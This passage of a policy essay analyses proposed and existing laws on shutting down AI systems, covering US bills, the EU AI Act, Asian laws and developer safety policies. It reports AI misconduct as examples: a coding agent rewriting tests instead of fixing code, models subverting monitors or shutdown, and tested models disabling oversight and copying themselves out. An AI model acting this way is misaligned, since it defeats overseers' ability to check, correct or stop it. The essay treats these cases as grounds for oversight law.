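The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples are serious: disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. But the definition isn't limited to these examples and has no threshold of harm. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead. Nobody intended that goal, so on a literal reading the company has 15 days to report a loss of control to the Secretary. A court might well interpret the definition in light of its examples and exclude the coding agent,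 but until then cautious companies would probably report many trivial incidents.

The definition fits human misuse less well. If criminals use a model to plan an attack and it does exactly what they ask, they intended the goal but the developer did not. The phrase "developer or operator" doesn't make clear whose intention matters when the two disagree, or whether a customer counts as an operator.

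The Secretary must also determine that an incident "has occurred", so a model's ability to cause a catastrophe would not by itself justify an order. Supporters have described the power more broadly. In the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm, and the sponsors say the bill deals with models that have insufficient guardrails. In the text, credible risk is a condition for the graduated framework but not for an emergency order, and weak safeguards are not a covered incident. The Secretary would not always have to wait for casualties, though, because a model that hides its actions from a monitor has already caused a covered incident.

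### From the order to the court

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could include any of the four basic actions and, because the wording is open-ended, probably also milder steps such as throttling.

The company would then have to notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. CISA would check this through an audit, an on-site inspection, the system's operating data or another forensic review. SB 1047 had no comparable procedure for establishing that a model had stopped. Without a definition of full shutdown, an inspector who found that the model had stopped responding but its agent programs were still running could not be sure whether the company had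 shut it down.

If the order arrives at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request does not suspend the order. If the company asks right at the deadline, the Secretary has until noon the following Monday to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill doesn't expressly prevent the court from suspending the order in the meantime, but the company would have to persuade the court to do so.

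An order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting one. A company that had fixed the problem could ask the Secretary to let it restart, but the bill would not require the Secretary to agree.

A violation of the Act could cost up to $2 million a day, and a violation of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. CISA would first have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would weigh factors such as good faith and past violations. For a company at the $500 million threshold, a $20 million penalty is nearly fifteen times its daily revenue from the technology. A company that earns $36.5 billion a year from it, or $100 million a day, would lose only a fifth of that revenue and might find it cheaper to pay than to stop. The Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask for a court order, which a company can't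 treat as just another expense.

One clause weakens all of this by excusing any violation caused by a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown mechanism that fails when used looks very much like a technical defect. Read literally, the clause would let a company whose mechanism failed during an emergency avoid every penalty by repairing it within 30 days, however much damage the model did in that time. Legislators could fix this by limiting the clause to defects that a company finds before an incident.

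### The case for the bill

Supporters mostly argue that the bill closes a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says in the announcement that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. Lieu argues that the gap matters more as AI moves from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, supports the bill as a step but says addressing the risk of human extinction will take more work.

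Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues for the bill on commercial grounds. He compares it to a car's brakes, which make it possible to drive fast, and expects developers who can stop their agents to ship sooner and win customers in markets where mistakes are expensive. But if he is right, developers already have good reason to build in that ability without a law. A mandate makes more sense for harms to people who are not customers, such as the owners of a network that an agent attacks.

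The announcement also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. These results are evidence that the public wants somebody to be able to stop AI, but weak evidence for this bill's revenue test or choice of agency, which few respondents can have had in mind.

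Another supporter, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, points to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Such behavior is a reason to want a kill switch, but also to doubt that one would work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Requiring a switch by law would not by itself make it effective against a model that resists.

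### The case against

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop something like a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about the order, since the Secretary must first learn of an incident, consult two other officials and make a determination, while an intrusion may take minutes. The capability duty partly addresses his concern, because the company would already have controls in place and could use them without waiting for an order. But under the 15-day reporting period, a company could comply and still leave the Secretary unaware of an incident for two weeks.

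Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. The bill does not prevent companies from building better controls than the Secretary's rule requires, but the concern has some merit unless the rule also requires them to test and time their shutdowns.

His argument about competition rests on commercial drones. He says the United States required years of approvals while China was more permissive, and China came to dominate the market. He adds that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. The drone comparison seems weak, because the capability duty doesn't require a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model. His point about foreign systems is stronger, although the definition of a covered entity isn't limited to American companies. A Chinese firm that sold access to its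 model in the United States could qualify if it earned enough, but it would be difficult to collect a penalty from a firm with no American assets.

Thierer's most serious objection is that the government could abuse a kill switch. He considers any government-mandated kill switch over an information or communications technology extremely dangerous, and raises First Amendment concerns. Reason recalls a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because government control might threaten speech. The Kill Switch Act offers some protection. The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident, must keep it proportionate and must report it to Congress, and a court can review it. But the company must comply before contesting the order, which may last indefinitely. The duty to be able to suspend users has also received too little attention. It includes users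 whom the Secretary identifies as likely to violate a company's terms of service, which often prohibit legal speech. The Secretary can order such a suspension only after a covered incident, but a company that depended on the government's goodwill might act on an informal request.

The Kill Switch Act resolves some of what Klaassen and Frazier find unclear about kill switches. It names the official who would order a shutdown and sets the conditions for doing so, though the definition of loss of control makes those conditions far too broad. The Act is least clear about what a switch would shut off.

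### Stopping training and internal use: the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill lists the activities that would have to stop, including training, whereas the Kill Switch Act lists technical actions. An order could cover all of an activity or only part of it, such as particular users, purposes or channels of access, and could allow the activity to continue if specified safeguards are in place.

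The emergency power covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It has no revenue test, so it would cover the start-up in the earlier example from its first day, as well as models used only by a company's own researchers.

The risk must be that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with a biological weapon and a model's escape from human control. An imminent risk may be present or impending, so the Secretary of Commerce doesn't have to wait for an incident. The two bills would apply to different emergencies. If testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the Secretary of Commerce might have grounds for an order, but the Secretary of Homeland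 Security would not, since no incident had occurred. If a model hid minor actions from a monitor, only the Secretary of Homeland Security might have grounds.

Unless it provided otherwise, an order would also apply to fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model, to versions merged with another model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could evade an order by training a replacement to imitate the banned model.

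The procedure is much more detailed than in the Kill Switch Act. The Secretary normally begins with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after that to decide, so if the developer waits until day 10, the Secretary may have only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state the criteria for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. Except on constitutional claims, no court can intervene until there is a final order, so a developer might have to keep a model suspended for six weeks before a judge looks at the evidence. Violations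 could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

The Kill Switch Act would supply the capability duty that the FRONTIER Act lacks, but enacting both bills would create a conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that procedure. The Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could argue that an order under the Kill Switch Act rests on a past incident, but a developer would argue in court that an official who shuts down a model after an incident is usually worried about another one. Adding one sentence to either bill would resolve the conflict.

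### Stopping an agent or a release

Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, the organization whose network an AI agent is using would be the one to stop it. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, says that most organizations can't reliably tell how many unauthorized agents are running in their systems or who built them. Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for finding agents, verifying who operates them, and allowing, denying or revoking their access and actions at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, but the standards would only be guidance for everyone else.

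This kind of stop doesn't end inference anywhere, and an agent that loses access to one company's network can continue on another. But the organization doesn't need the developer's cooperation or have to know who the developer is, so the stop would work even against an agent running on a stolen model.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes a draft under negotiation in the Senate that would let the government intervene earlier, by blocking the release of certain advanced models it considers unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Senate majority leader John Thune is leading the talks with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override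 state AI laws. Blocking a release would stop a model before copies reach other people, but this power would not obviously let officials stop a model that is already public or one that a company uses only internally.

Two further bills from September, one in each chamber, are both titled the AI Emergency Button Act. The title does not specify what the button would stop or who would press it. ITPro reported that the attempt to fast-track the Senate bill failed.

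### Where the bills stood at the end of 2026

| Proposal | What stops | Who decides | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Inference, some or all user access, or the whole system | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26 |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, deployment or internal use | Secretary of Commerce, on an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House, with a text dated July 22 |
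| Stop Rogue AI Act | An agent's access and actions on a network | The organization that runs the network | Introduced in the House in September |
| Senate draft | The release of a model | The federal government, subject to court challenge | Under negotiation in mid-September, with no published text |

(Gottheimer's office dates the introduction of the Stop Rogue AI Act to September 9, while ITPro gives September 15.)

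Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* traces the FRONTIER Act to the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released earlier, and calls that draft the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at comprehensive AI legislation. But News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported on September 28 that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the November elections, and that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing by then concerned electricity costs. None of the kill-switch proposals appears to have become law by December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed both chambers by then.

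## Which laws in force require that an AI system can be stopped?

A few governments already have rules for stopping AI systems, though SB 1047 never became law and Congress has passed none of the kill-switch bills. Perez looked for such rules in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding ones in seven: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese regulations, Vietnam's AI law, and a California law on labeling AI-generated content. Only the EU act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four concern the supply of a service or a customer's use of it.

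Most of these rules allow or require someone to stop something. Of the seven, only the EU act appears to make a company build in the means of stopping, and that requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. So none of the forty currently imposes a binding duty, like the one in SB 1047, to have the capability to shut a system down.

### What the survey counted

Perez included national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, along with technical standards and company safety frameworks. He left out laws that ban a particular output, such as intimate deepfakes, and laws on older activities that now use AI. His criteria therefore exclude a Texas statute that requires officials to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorization of an unsafe driverless vehicle, although it plainly lets them stop an AI system. He doesn't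 claim to cover every country. Several large ones, including India, Canada and the United Kingdom, had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

A provision counted if it allowed someone to order that a system or service be interrupted, or required someone to interrupt it or make interruption possible. Duties to report or assess, general penalties, and measures that cut off only one user did not count. Several of the remaining thirty-three instruments recommend a means of stopping a system but do not require one. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework describes mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system whose behavior is inconsistent with its intended use.

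The figure of seven out of forty slightly understates how often the law requires that an AI system can be stopped. Thirteen of the forty are state statutes on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem, and none of them requires the operator to end a conversation. Nine more are technical standards or company frameworks, most of which have no legal force. If the chatbot statutes counted as one entry, the figure would be seven out of 28.

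But two of the seven laws are borderline, and a stricter count might include only five. The California law requires an AI provider to revoke the license of a customer who disables its labeling, which closely resembles the single-user measures that Perez excludes. The newer Korean law lets a minister order a company to end a violation, which is close to a general enforcement remedy.

### The EU's stop button

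The AI Act places its most detailed requirements on high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose, such as screening job applicants or serving as a safety component of a medical device. A frontier model becomes subject to these rules when somebody builds it into a high-risk system, not merely because it is powerful. A simple program for sorting résumés may therefore need a stop button even if a far more capable coding agent does not.

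The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In all, four parties have some part in a stop:

| Who | What they may or must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| The person overseeing the system for the deployer | May interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure (Article 14) | When that person judges it necessary |
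| The deployer | Must suspend its own use and notify others (Article 26) | On reason to consider that use according to the instructions may present a risk |
| The provider | Must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system, as appropriate (Article 20) | On reason to consider that the system does not comply with the Act |
| The national market surveillance authority | Can require correction, withdrawal or recall (Articles 79 to 83) | On finding a risk, or a persistent formal breach such as missing documentation |

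Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the overseer can halt it in a safe state. The provider must also describe its oversight measures in the technical documentation and explain them in the instructions for use. A recital, which is not binding but helps courts interpret the Act, adds that a system should have built-in constraints it cannot override. No public authority may press the stop button or order the overseer to press it.

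The duty to suspend use requires a deployer to stop using a system, but it depends on what the deployer can see. Suppose a bank follows the instructions for a credit-scoring system, and the system starts rejecting nearly every applicant from one district. The bank may have reason to consider this a risk and suspend its use of the system. But the provider wrote the instructions, and as Perez points out, the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find dangers that the provider missed. Other banks can keep using the system until they notice the problem themselves or hear of it from the provider.

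These procedures are slow for an emergency. An authority that finds a risk in a non-compliant system can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. Providers have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died and two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The Act specifies whom each party must notify, but Perez found no duty to confirm that a system has stopped running.

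Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to stop a system. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, generally becomes the provider. The original provider must then cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but mainly to help show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act doesn't oblige the original provider to help stop the system, even if the system still runs on the original provider's servers.

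### Why the button has to wait until 2027

The stop-button requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

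The Omnibus also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. National authorities have formally had powers over high-risk systems since August 2026, but those powers probably apply to few systems until the classification rules take effect.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. The Act's obligations won't apply to a high-risk system that a company puts on the market before the relevant date, unless the system's design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a résumé-screening program in November 2027 and still be selling it without a stop button in 2032. Systems intended for public authorities have a firm deadline of August 2, 2030.

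The European Parliament and Council moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements and told the European Commission, the EU's executive, to write the relevant ones into machinery law by August 2, 2028. For several other kinds of product, the Commission can limit Article 14 where existing safety law already gives equal protection. That seems sensible for products that already need an emergency stop, though a machine's emergency stop may not affect a model running on a distant server.

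### Withdrawing or recalling a model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include today's frontier models. Article 93 has applied to them since August 2, 2026. It allows the Commission to "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). Perez notes that a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

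Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes measures such as recalling a model as steps for the most extreme case. But Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets a looser condition for requesting a recall than for the milder step of requesting measures to reduce a model's risks. The milder step requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale risk from the most capable models. For a recall, the Commission only has to consider it "necessary and appropriate". An EU court would presumably expect stronger evidence for a more severe measure, but Article 93 doesn't specify how much.

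The Commission may, but need not, first hold a structured dialogue with the provider through its AI Office, the unit that oversees general-purpose models. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Article 93 sets no time limit for the dialogue.

None of the three market measures clearly amounts to a shutdown. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the provision, gives the Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which is supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A withdrawal stops only that supply, so a company could still train the model, run instances of it for research in California, and serve customers in Brazil.

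The effect of a withdrawal inside the EU depends on how customers get the model. If they send requests to the developer's servers, each answer is arguably a new act of supply, so a withdrawal would seem to them like a shutdown. If they have already downloaded the weights, a withdrawal does not stop any of those copies.

A recall goes further, since Article 3 of the Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure aimed at returning it to the provider or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. Disabling use comes close to ending inference. But Article 93 provides for recalling a model, and the Act defines recall only for systems. A court would probably apply the same definition to models, since "recall" would otherwise have no defined meaning in Article 93.

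Even so, the definition of recall suits model weights poorly. It comes from product-safety law, where a customer who returns a product no longer has it, but someone who sends back a file still has a copy. The definition also depends on a measure's aim, not its result, so a developer that told every known customer to delete its copy might count as having recalled the model even if half of them ignored the message. And it refers only to systems made available to deployers, a category that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so copies on home computers may fall outside it.

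### The AI Office's power over systems

The Omnibus gave the Commission another way to stop some of the same AI. It put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that a frontier developer runs on its own model. The AI Office has the powers of a national authority over these systems, including withdrawal and recall. The definition of recall covers systems, so an order could require the company to disable the chatbot's use in the EU. Periodic penalties for disobeying could reach 5 percent of average daily income or turnover.

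This is probably the EU's best legal means of stopping a frontier company's own product, but it excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, which remain under national authorities, and most products that one company builds on another's model. A national authority worried about a system under the AI Office's control must ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Office can act sooner on its own initiative, and would have to in an emergency.

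### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. A developer that has signed the safety chapter decides for itself whether its model's systemic risks are acceptable. If it does not find them acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary".

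The Code lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess, and describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A signatory that found it couldn't shut down its own model would therefore have to treat this as a systemic risk. This is the closest the EU's rules come to requiring developers to be able to shut down frontier models. However, the remedy of taking a model off the market does little about a model that its developer can't turn off.

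A developer's commitments under the Code can affect the size of a fine, but the European Parliament and Council say such codes have limited legal effect. Following a code does not create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

The Asian laws rely more on public authorities that can order a stop:

| Law | What stops | Who decides | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
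| Korea: Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Operation of the technology and services to outsiders | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea: AI Framework Act, Article 40 | A violation of the Act | The Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation that finds a violation |
| Vietnam: Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | The system, through temporary suspension or recall | The developer or provider, or a state agency | A serious incident |
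| China: Generative AI Measures (2023) | Illegal content, or the service | The provider for content, regulators for the service | Discovery of the content, or refusal to correct a violation |
| China: Human-like Interactive AI Measures (2026) | Some functions, or the service | The provider, or regulators | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation |

(In both sets of Chinese measures, regulators can also order a stop when the circumstances of a violation are serious.)

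Korea's emergency shutdown provision dates from June 2020, before the current generation of chatbots. The official English translation calls the agency's instruction a request, but the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency can act without waiting for an injury or proving a violation, which suits an emergency. But the trigger is narrow, so a model that was stealing from bank accounts would not qualify unless the theft also threatened somebody's life or health.

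An agency can send the request to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. If it knew that a Korean business was running an open-weight model it had downloaded, it could therefore order the business to stop. SB 1047 would not have covered that copy.

The power is weakened because companies don't have to prepare for a shutdown. The Minister of Science and ICT may publish minimum protection measures, including measures for emergency shutdown, but can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company that had never built a shutdown mechanism might cite that as good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts the power would work in an emergency, because many agencies have it and none is in charge. He may be right about coordination, but the arrangement does let a health or transport agency act without waiting for another ministry.

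Korea's newer law, the AI Framework Act, took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies it covers must monitor and respond to safety accidents, and providers of high-impact AI must assign people to oversee it. The law does not require a way to stop the system, though both tasks would be difficult without one. If a company offers high-impact AI without human oversight, the minister can order it to correct the violation, which may mean not offering the system until someone oversees it. The law mentions the older emergency shutdown only in a provision for funding research into how to implement it, which suggests that Korean legislators knew the mechanism was unfinished.

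Vietnam's law has been in force since March 1, 2026. Perez considers its division of responsibility the most complete of any national law in his survey. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the response. A state agency can require a suspension or recall "when necessary", whether or not the company has refused to act. But a company may choose to repair a system while it keeps running, so an incident does not automatically lead to a stop.

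Vietnam has a stricter temporary rule for AI systems that were already running when its law took effect. These systems have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Until then, the state can have them suspended or terminated if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm. Under Article 12, it can do this to newer systems only after a serious incident. Legislators could sensibly make the earlier trigger permanent, because suspending a system after a catastrophic first incident would prevent little of the harm.

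China's 2023 measures treat stopping mainly as a way to control information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. Regulators normally warn a company, criticize it publicly or order corrections before suspending the service. For services from abroad, regulators can have other Chinese bodies take technical measures, which presumably means blocking access from within China while the model keeps running elsewhere.

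The 2026 measures, in force since July 15, cover services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop offering it, and keep the relevant records. Providers must also plan for the end of a service and notify users beforehand. Perez found no other rule in force on what to preserve when a system stops, but this one would not apply to most coding agents. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000), so the order to stop the service matters far more to a large company.

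An order to suspend a service under either set of Chinese measures only cuts off access to the service. It would therefore work well against a chatbot that was harming the public, but less well against a model that was dangerous inside the company that made it.

### American states require reports

No American law specifically about AI gives an official the power to halt a running system. At the federal level, Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 provides only for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a model.

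The closest state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to bring out the behavior.

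California law gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York law will give them 72 hours to report to an office within the Department of Financial Services. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and let the developer report to any suitable authority, including the police. A developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty.

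The laws do not specify what officials should do after receiving a report. If a developer discovers that its model has disabled a monitoring system and may be about to cause deaths, it must report this within a day. The official who receives the report can ask the company to shut the model down, but neither statute authorizes an order if the company refuses. The official would have to find another legal basis, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. Perez cites a similar warning from Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who argue that reports may sit in state agencies with limited authority and too little expertise to respond.

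## What have AI developers promised about stopping their models?

Frontier developers have published policies on when they would hold back or halt their own models, and journalists have sometimes called such promises a "kill switch". The term covers promises to stop a model that is already running, to pause a model's training, and not to develop or release a dangerous model.

Developers promise to hold back a release or pause training much more often than they promise to stop a model that people are already using. Holding back a release keeps the model away from customers, but the company's own staff can still use it. Pausing training leaves every finished model running. Neither helps with a danger discovered after launch, when the company would have to stop the released model.

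The word "deployment" makes the promises harder to tell apart, because it can mean either launching a model or continuing to supply it. If a company promises not to deploy a dangerous model and means only the launch, the promise has no effect once the model is public. If the company means continuing supply, it would also have to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous after launch.

### The Seoul commitments

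Sixteen companies agreed to voluntary commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among them. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it considered a risk intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The UK government, which announced the commitments with South Korea, presented this as a step for extreme cases.

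Press reports made the promise sound more mechanical by calling it a "kill switch". The Fortune headline for Sloan (2024), *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, also mentioned preventing "Terminator-style risks". A story in Newsday (2024) and AccessWDUN reported that in extreme cases companies would have to "hit the kill switch and stop developing". Das (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, also used the term "kill switch" but described the policy as a halt to development.

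These reporters were partly right, since the companies did promise to halt development, among other things. But "kill switch" suggests a device for turning off a running model, which the companies did not promise to build. A developer that had no way to stop its models could have kept the promise by never launching a dangerous one.

The commitments are less clear about what companies must do after a launch. Suppose a company releases a model in March and learns in June that it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If the company hosts the model and no safeguard fixes the problem, a promise not to deploy could reasonably require withdrawing it, since the company would otherwise still be supplying it. But the company could argue that it broke no promise because it deployed the model in March, before it knew of the risk. It would also be judging its own compliance, because each company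 set its own thresholds.

### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, commits the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. Anthropic would apply that label if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research had begun to speed up progress dramatically.

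If Anthropic had such a model, or soon would, and had clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor that had or would soon have such a model could make that argument, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

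These conditions don't cover the most worrying case, in which Anthropic and a careless competitor are both a month away from a highly capable model. Anthropic would have no lead, and not every competitor would be safe, so the policy would not commit it to any delay. Anthropic designed the policy this way deliberately, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against pausing development unilaterally, but it is weaker for a model already in use, because a company can withdraw a dangerous product for a few weeks and keep training its successor.

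Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that, outside the two situations, it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Perez concludes that the policy does not address a model already running. That is true of the policy's firm promises, but the promise to consider "pausing deployment" most naturally covers withdrawing a model from use, because a company can't pause a launch that has already happened.

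Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models, explaining whether their benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide how to proceed. If the case for going ahead depends largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, must also approve the report. But the policy does not specify any finding that would require Anthropic to withdraw a model.

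### An earlier promise to withdraw models

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required stronger safeguards for a model that crossed certain capability thresholds. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it would try interim measures, such as blocking some responses, using a less capable model for one subject, or making its automated monitoring more sensitive. If these were not enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one until it could put the required safeguards in place. If the problem was weak protection against theft, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

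This was a promise to stop a running model. It specified what would trigger the stop, what users would get instead and, unlike SB 1047 or the AI Kill Switch Act, when the model could be restarted. Anthropic also promised to write procedures for pausing training and for restricting access in an emergency, and to test them with exercises. Version 3.4 contains none of these commitments, so Perez's finding holds for Anthropic's current policy, but it would not have held a year earlier.

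The old promise had limits too. It did not clearly cover instances that Anthropic ran for its own research. Anthropic itself judged whether the interim measures were adequate, and expected that it would rarely need the stronger ones. It also reserved the right to lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without comparable measures.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the commitment to pause dates back to the first version of the policy and changed substantially in version 3.0, which Anthropic released on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the same day, gives its author's personal views. The author expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Any developer can revise its own voluntary policy, which is a good reason for a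 legislature to prefer a statute.

### OpenAI's halt to development

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

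Read literally, "specified" would let OpenAI resume development once it had written down what the safeguards should be. A separate rule largely fixes this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Neither rule makes clear whether a halt to development would also stop employees from using the model for other work.

For a model already in use, OpenAI mainly promises to investigate. If it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working, it will check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. When a severe risk develops quickly, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, should coordinate with management for "immediate reaction as needed". That could include withdrawing the model, but OpenAI does not mention withdrawal or describe what would make it necessary.

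The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The advisory group can't block it, but the board may reverse it and require a different one. The board could therefore presumably order the withdrawal of a model that management wanted to keep running.

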